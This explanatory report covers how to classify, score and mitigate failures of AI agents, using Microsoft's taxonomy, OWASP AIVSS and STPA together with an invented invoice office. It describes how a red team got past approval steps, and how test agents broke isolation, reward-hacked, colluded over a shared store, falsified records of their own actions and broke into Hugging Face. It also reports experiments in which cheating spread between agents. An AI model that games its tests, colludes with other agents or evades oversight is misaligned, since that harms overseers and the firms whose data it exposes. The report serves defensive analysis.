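The 2026 revision of Microsoft's taxonomy came with four groups of mitigations. Microsoft does not sort them by where they act, so the right-hand column is an independent interpretation.

| Group | What Microsoft recommends | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | List every plugin, tool and prompt template; check where each came from; scan descriptions for hidden instructions; fix the versions in use | On a cause, by keeping tampered parts out |
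| Identity between agents | Make agents prove their identity cryptographically; refuse extra permissions based only on an agent's own claim | On damage, by stopping a compromised agent from gaining more power |
| Human approval | Split combined actions into steps; require stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or affect a lot; ask under fixed conditions; watch for unusual patterns of requests | Just before the action, whatever the cause |
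| Long sessions | Record where information came from; keep trusted instructions apart from outside content; limit how much outside content can influence the agent | Mostly on a cause, though the limit also reduces damage |

These measures mainly prevent harmful actions or stop an attack from spreading. None of those in Microsoft's announcement reverses a completed action, so the office would have to arrange payment recalls separately.

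Better approvals would help most with cases A and B. Microsoft advises basing the approval request on the tool call instead of the agent's description of it. In case A, the agent might describe the payment as "this month's invoice from our usual supplier", while the tool call would show an unfamiliar account number.

The 80% success rate assumed for confirmation may be too optimistic. Microsoft's red team often got past approval steps, sometimes by wearing people down with requests or by splitting a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. If the manager stopped paying attention and confirmation prevented only half of wrong payments, it would save 100,000. The filter would come first at any success rate below 57.5%. Asking the manager only about new accounts and large sums might keep the rate higher because there would be fewer requests to read.

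Microsoft puts an inventory of components first in its list of actions for the current quarter. In the invented example, this would prevent none of the three losses, because none came from a tampered plugin. Microsoft argues that supply chain and identity checks are hard to add to a finished system and cost substantially less if engineers build them in from the start. It gives no cost figures, but the argument is plausible. A firm that is still designing its agent may reasonably do this work before buying a filter, which it can add later.

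### Scoring severity

Security teams often rank problems by a severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can exploit them and what damage follows, but it wasn't designed for agents. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) reports that version 3.1 cannot directly represent runaway computing costs or agents caught in loops, so analysts have to use approximations, which give quite different attacks similar scores. *SkillVetBench* (2026), which examines add-ons for agents, describes an add-on whose instructions create a way for data to leak, a problem that scores only 1.84 on CVSS.

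Different methods can rank the same attacks differently. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scores attacks with CVSS and with an older OWASP method that combines likelihood and impact. One attack is medium under CVSS but low under the OWASP method. The OWASP method also labels an attack scoring 33.1 as medium and another scoring 32.1 as high, apparently because it assigns labels from separate bands for likelihood and impact.

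OWASP has since developed a scoring system for agents, called AIVSS. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from the CVSS score and adds an amount for features of the agent that could make the flaw more dangerous:

Uplift = (10 − *B*) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*

Score = (*B* + uplift) × *M*

*B* is the CVSS score, version 4.0. *F* is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1:

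- freedom to act without human approval
- access to tools
- control through ordinary language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictability
- difficulty of tracing its decisions
- memory between sessions
- ability to change identity or permissions
- interaction with other agents
- ability to modify itself

*T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation, and 0.67 with strong mitigation.

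In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. Adding the uplift to the CVSS score gives a final score of 7.1, which moves the problem from low to high severity.

When the uplift is much larger than the original score, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. If the assistant had no long-term memory and couldn't change its own goals, the factors would add up to 4.5 and the score would fall to 5.5, or medium. The separate factors are probably more useful than the final score, because an engineer can use them to see which features to restrict.

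The final score works less well for deciding which mitigations come first. The table shows how OWASP's ten worked examples fall into the severity bands.

| Band | Using CVSS alone | Using AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Critical (9.0–10.0) | 3 | 7 |
| High (7.0–8.9) | 3 | 3 |
| Medium (4.0–6.9) | 3 | 0 |
| Low (0.1–3.9) | 1 | 0 |

OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, because the difference between 9.4 and 9.7 doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in damage. Seven of the ten examples are therefore tied for first place. The formula makes such ties likely for any powerful agent. If the factors add up to 8 and someone has demonstrated an attack, even a flaw with a CVSS score of 1.0 gets an AIVSS score of 8.0.

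The scores are also little help in choosing between mitigations. All strong mitigations get the same factor of 0.67, whether they stop 80% of attacks or 99%. A strong mitigation therefore lowers even the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, which is rated medium. OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional value that it will adjust as organisations report results. Case B is hard to score at all, because CVSS scoring depends on how an attacker would exploit a flaw.

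Severity scores can still produce a useful shortlist. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) used an earlier version of AIVSS to assess 48 threats to Google's protocol for agents that make payments. They scored each threat for each system design it applied to, and eight reached the high band in at least one of five designs. They then built working attacks for all eight. The results also show a risk in relying on approvals, because a payment can carry a valid signature and still not be what the user wanted if someone manipulated the information the agent used to prepare it.

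Ratings made without a formula can also bunch together. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* judges failures by the scope of the harm, whether anyone can reverse it, how freely the agent was acting and how easily someone could notice the problem in time. It rates all 12 of its examples high or critical, partly because it assumes a typical high-stakes setting. The survey describes these ratings as illustrative and unvalidated. Its four criteria are still useful for assessing a failure when a firm has no loss figures.

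### A catalogue of 831 mitigations

A ranking can only include mitigations that somebody has thought of. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) collects 831 mitigations from 13 documents and sorts them into four categories with 23 subcategories. The documents mostly concern developers of the most capable general-purpose AI, so many of the mitigations are too broad for one firm's invoice agent.

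| Category | Mitigations | Examples of subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management, protection for whistleblowers |
| Technical and security | 101 | Model safety engineering, security of models and infrastructure |
| Operational process | 295 | Testing and auditing, incident response and recovery |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Incident reporting, user rights and recourse |
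| Unclassified | 16 | "Safety culture", "avoiding hype" |

These categories describe kinds of action, not the risks they reduce. Saeri and colleagues tried grouping the mitigations by risk, but found that more of them fitted a structure based on the stages of a system's life and the split between technical and human measures. Only seven of the 13 documents explicitly link their mitigations to risks, and four make no link at all. A firm that starts with a known loss therefore can't look up the mitigations for it. Saeri and colleagues call linking mitigations to risks a critical next step.

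The number of entries in a category doesn't show how well its measures work. Testing and auditing, the largest subcategory, has 127 entries, while staged deployment (releasing a system to more users step by step) has eight. Saeri and colleagues did not assess effectiveness, cost or how measures interact, all of which the office needs for its calculation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which hosts the database, instructs AI assistants that use it to keep mitigation actions separate from evidence that those actions work.

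The catalogue is more useful as a check for gaps. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* gives input filters as an example of model safety engineering, so the office's filter clearly belongs there. Going through the other headings, the office would notice that it has nothing under incident response and recovery, and might then agree a recall procedure with its bank. Under user rights and recourse, it might realise that the unpaid contractor in case B can report the mistake only by replying to the agent.

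## Looking for new and compound harms

A catalogue of mitigations can reveal a missing defence, but only against harms that somebody has already named. Some harms are on no list because nobody has seen them yet. Others are *compound harms*, which several steps, failures or agents produce together, even if none of them is alarming alone.

Suppose that on Monday an agent at the invoice office merges two address-book entries that look like duplicates. On Wednesday the manager, facing a long queue, lets payments under 5,000 go through without confirmation. On Friday another agent pays 4,000 to the merged entry, which now holds the wrong namesake's account. An analyst could label this "unconfirmed action", as in Case B, but that label loses three things:

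- the order, since a merge after Friday would have done no harm to this payment;
- the combination, since the manager might have caught the mistake under Tuesday's rules;
- the spread, since every agent that uses the address book will repeat the mistake until somebody corrects it.

Longer lists can't solve this because there are too many possible sequences of failures. *AgentDoG* has 14 failure modes, which gives 14 × 13 × 12 = 2,184 possible sequences of three different modes. An office that wants to study sequences has to record them as they happen.

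### Steps that look harmless one at a time

Microsoft's red team got past approval steps with chains like this, in which no single action clearly needed human review but the combined result did. In several tests, the chain ended in stolen data or access to further systems even though nobody did anything after starting the agent.

The failure modes also enabled one another. Many of the most damaging chains depended on the agent first disclosing how it was built. An analyst who labelled each event separately might have recorded that disclosure as a minor leak. Microsoft concludes that a monitor has to examine behaviour across a whole session, which most of the systems it tested could not do. It doesn't report how often chains succeeded, and a red team looks for the ones that work, so the finding shows that such chains are possible but not how common they are.

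### The break-in at Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest independent account of how OpenAI's agents behaved when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It was published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

To test how well its models could exploit security flaws, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Many were accidentally given an impossible task. Agents looking for ways to cheat noticed traces of one another in a shared software store and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

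The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. They had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but the benchmark's published paper had led them to believe that an automated judge would read their records and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI wasn't running this check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their answers.

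The case fits all three kinds of list. The labels below are an independent interpretation.

| Basis | Plausible label | What the label omits |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Reward hacking: breaking the rules to get a passing score | The impossible tasks and the cooperation among hundreds of agents |
| Component | The shared software store | Weaknesses at Hugging Face, and the agents' false belief about the scoring |
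| Consequence | Unauthorised access to a company's data and credentials | The motive, and the damage to OpenAI's own records |

Reward hacking explains why the agents started, but it doesn't describe some of their behavior well. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and that recruiters pressed others to do the same. An agent that gives up its own score for its peers isn't hacking its own reward in any ordinary sense. OWASP's "insecure inter-agent communication" also fits poorly because it concerns faked or intercepted messages. These messages were mostly genuine, and the problem was that the agents could send them at all.

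Classifying by component also misses part of this case. Much of the agents' effort went into fooling a judge that they expected but that did not exist, so an analyst could inspect every part of the test system and never find it.

The consequence label is the easiest to agree on. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering with public models. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents were responsible, so anyone labelling the case that day would reasonably have blamed a malicious outsider. When OpenAI disclosed its role five days later, the source label had to change, but the consequence label still applied. However, the consequence label doesn't distinguish this case from an ordinary data theft. It also leaves out what happened inside OpenAI, where about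 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small tests in which agents falsified the record of their own actions.

METR's counts are more reliable than its account of motives. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts to review, most of them extremely long, so they had AI agents do much of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model misled the investigators.

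### One incident or six

Even the number of incidents depends on who keeps the record. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to label news reports, and its entries don't represent the organisation's official views. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) lists economic and reputational harm to business. The monitor has at least five more entries for the same events, so anyone counting entries would find at least six incidents. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) treats the events as a malfunction during testing, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises the agents' coordination.

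The AI Incident Database uses one record for the incident, which lists both OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed and includes a dated sequence of events in the editors' notes. This is a better model for compound harms because it counts the event once and keeps its parts in order.

### Warnings that nobody joined up

The sequence began two months before the break-in. The events below come from OpenAI's technical report, and the right-hand column shows how someone might have classified each one on its own.

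| Date | What happened | Likely heading |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet and fails | Failed attempt |
| 12–13 May | Agents leave notes for one another in the software store | Odd use of a tool |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Access violation |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Network alert |
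| 4–5 July | The store fails, and responders find that agents have taken control of it | Outage; security flaw |
| 7 July | Security tests resume after repairs | Closed |
| 8–13 July | Agents build a new message board and break into Hugging Face | Major incident |

Each heading is reasonable, and the repairs in early July addressed the flaw that responders had found. But OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or understand why communication between agents mattered. Other staff had already noticed it twice. A record that linked the events would have shown the same behaviour returning in May and June, though the pattern is much easier to see in hindsight.

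### Cheating that spreads between agents

When the attack began, over 90% of the agents that had already been on the message board for several hours quickly joined in. Such a case can't show whether the agents influenced one another or whether each would have done the same alone, but experiments can distinguish between the two explanations.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade using tricks to pass that test, and an honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually marked "accepted" or "rejected". The results below are for one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

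| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but this did not stop other agents from copying them. When an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat before anyone had accepted it, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the cheat had been accepted in the record.

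A firm that tests its agents singly would see only the 7%. In a team of 16, this rate suggests about one cheat per round. But if each agent has a 7% chance of cheating independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 0.69

If the automatic check accepts that cheat and everyone can read it, 94% of the team may cheat in the next round. The expected number of cheats then rises from about one to between 10 and 11. The single-agent test was accurate for an agent working alone, but it couldn't measure the response to a teammate's cheat because there were no teammates. Li and colleagues also argue that tests of single agents cannot predict dangers such as collusion and cascading failures.

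The effect did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. In the networks, part of the gap between 44% and 2% may come from the problem itself, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. The evidence that an accepted cheat spreads is stronger, because in those experiments Vaid changed only what the agents saw.

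Cheating also carried over less when agents shared less context. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The invoice office might therefore worry more about a shared log of "accepted" payments than about handover notes, although nobody has tested this with invoices.

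### Failure modes that need more than one agent

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, offer categories for what happens between agents. They sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate:

- *Miscoordination*: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Two office agents might each pay the same invoice.
- *Conflict*: agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Two departments' agents might each reserve the last of a shared budget.
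- *Collusion*: agents cooperate where people don't want them to. Suppliers' pricing agents might keep prices high together.

The Hugging Face case resembles collusion, but Hammond and colleagues describe collusion as a problem in competitive settings such as markets. The agents in OpenAI's test were supposed to be isolated, and they weren't competing.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The right-hand column applies these factors to the break-in, which happened after they wrote the list.

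| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Possible trace in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things, which can lead to deception or failed cooperation | Newcomers relied on older agents' notes about the scoring |
| Network effects | A small change in the connections changes the whole group's behaviour | One unplanned channel linked agents meant to be separate |
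| Selection pressures | Training or selection favours undesirable behaviour | OpenAI had trained some of the agents while an earlier message board existed |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and create feedback loops | Each success drew more agents into the attack |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make credible promises, or they keep harmful ones | Recruiters urged agents to honour promises to take risks |
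| Emergent agency | A group gains goals or abilities that its members lack | The group reached milestones that METR thinks single agents probably could not |
| Multi-agent security | Having many agents creates new attacks and weaknesses | Agents specialised in different parts of the break-in |

All seven factors seem to apply, partly because they are so broad. Hammond and colleagues say that the factors may overlap and that the list may be incomplete. Labeling this case with just one factor would be arbitrary, so the factors work better as questions to ask about every case. An analyst who asked about network effects before the test might have checked whether the agents were isolated.

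### Reading the leftovers

A firm can start looking for missing categories in the cases it already has. If three invoices in a quarter are filed under "other" and all three involve an account number the supplier mistyped, the firm has found a new category. It should review the "other" cases at fixed intervals, because each one looks too odd to matter when it arrives.

In their survey of attacks, Iyer and colleagues found that 161 of 2,521 groups (6%) matched no entry in their list. They reviewed all 161 by hand and dropped them as either outside the survey's scope or not attacks. That is a sensible check, but if the scope is too narrow, reviewers will discard the same kind of case however often it occurs.

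A small "other" category can also be misleading. When the models that labelled cases for *AgentDoG* missed the right category, they tended to choose a broad one, and hurried people probably do the same. Overfull categories therefore need attention too. Iyer and colleagues found 60 entries that each covered at least ten distinct techniques. The largest, for altered images, covered 126, and they propose splitting it into four.

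A good reason to split a category is that its cases need different tests or repairs. Size alone is a poor reason, since some failures are just common. If half of the office's "unconfirmed actions" come from forgotten rules and half from a manager who has stopped reading, the two halves need different repairs.

### Recording sequences and keeping cases aside

For each incident, the office could record every step with its time, the agent or person responsible, what they had read, and which earlier step made it possible. The address-book mistake would have three linked lines instead of one label. Near misses belong in the same record. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth.

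To test the list, the office needs incidents that were not used to create it. It could freeze the list in January and have two people separately label every new incident until April. Incidents that fit nowhere suggest missing categories, and disagreements between the two people suggest that some categories are unclear. The office should revise the list only after this test, because otherwise people will stretch the definitions until everything fits.

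Iyer and colleagues made a limited check of this kind. They found 18 relevant papers that their collection had missed, and every technique in them already had a place in the list. This is encouraging, but 18 papers is a small sample. Even if 15% of all such papers contained something new, a random sample of 18 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The techniques were also familiar, since other papers in the collection had cited them, so the check is weak evidence that the list covers unpublished attacks.

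The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify with Microsoft's taxonomy, which gained seven failure modes a month earlier. An older entry, for agents that put their objective ahead of safety, fits the motive. The closest new entry, inter-agent trust escalation, involves a compromised agent that lies about its identity or permissions. It doesn't cover hundreds of uncompromised agents pooling their efforts.

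### Starting from losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines controllers, their actions and the feedback they receive, needs no list of failures to begin with. Before examining any control action, the analyst names the losses that matter, such as an unpaid contractor, and then the states of the system that could lead to them, such as an invoice marked as settled when the right person has no money. For the manager's confirmation of a payment, the standard questions give the following:

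| How the action could be unsafe | Example in the invoice office |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | A small payment to a changed account skips confirmation |
| Someone takes it when it does harm | The manager confirms a payment to the wrong namesake |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The manager confirms, and then another agent changes the account |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The office drops confirmation after one good month |

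The last step is to explain how the case in each row could happen. The third case traces back to the shared address book, even though the manager, the agent and the address book may all be working as designed. STPA can therefore find harmful interactions in which no part has failed.

OpenAI's decision to pause a test is also a control action. Staff did not pause on 27 June, and the pause in July ended while leaders still lacked an important piece of feedback, that the message board existed. An analyst working before the events might have asked who could stop a test and what they would need to know. Finding the board itself would have been harder, because a drawing based on the intended design would have shown no link between the agents. The analyst would have had to question whether the agents were isolated, as well as examine the controls.

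### Benchmarks that state their gaps

Benchmark developers can help by stating which risks their tests leave out. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 72 (34%) explicitly state the risks they don't cover. Anyone who gets a good score on one of the other 138 has to work out for themselves which risks the benchmark didn't test.

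They also sorted the benchmarks by how well people understand the risks under test:

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks with fixed tests, such as a set list of harmful requests | 170 |
| Expected risks whose exact form is still unclear | 33 |
| Problems documented in other research but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 |
| Behaviour that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

Some imbalance is unavoidable, because a standard test needs a stated target. The two benchmarks in the last row could also reveal unexpected risks. In one of them, several agents interacted and were found to be capable of following one another like a herd. Stating which risks a benchmark excludes takes much less work than open-ended testing, but its makers can only list risks they have thought of. The 34% therefore measures openness about known gaps, and unknown gaps would remain even if the score were perfect.

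### Whether a list hides what it omits

A tester with ten categories and a week will probably spend the week on those ten, and once all ten are ticked, further searching can seem unnecessary. Yu and colleagues warn that concentrating on known risks can create unwarranted confidence. The events before the break-in suggest how this can happen, since "outage" and "security flaw" were accurate labels for problems with obvious repairs, and once those repairs were made it was easy to stop looking.

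Defenders of lists reply that people working without one also have blind spots, which nobody can see. Iyer and colleagues argue that an explicit grid makes gaps measurable and lets others check whether the gaps are closing. Their own grid had five cells with no known attack types. They judged that three represented plausible attacks missing from their collection, and that the other two would require an attacker to defeat two defences at once. The empty cells thus helped them identify possible compound attacks, even though they had designed each column around a single defence.

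The reply is convincing for gaps between things the list already names, but it fails when a whole row or column is missing, because a missing row or column doesn't appear as an empty cell. That grid, for example, has no cell for honest mistakes or for agents that copy one another. A firm can reduce the problem by having some of its analysts start from losses and recorded sequences before they see the list. Anything they find that doesn't fit the list is a gap they could not have found from the list alone.
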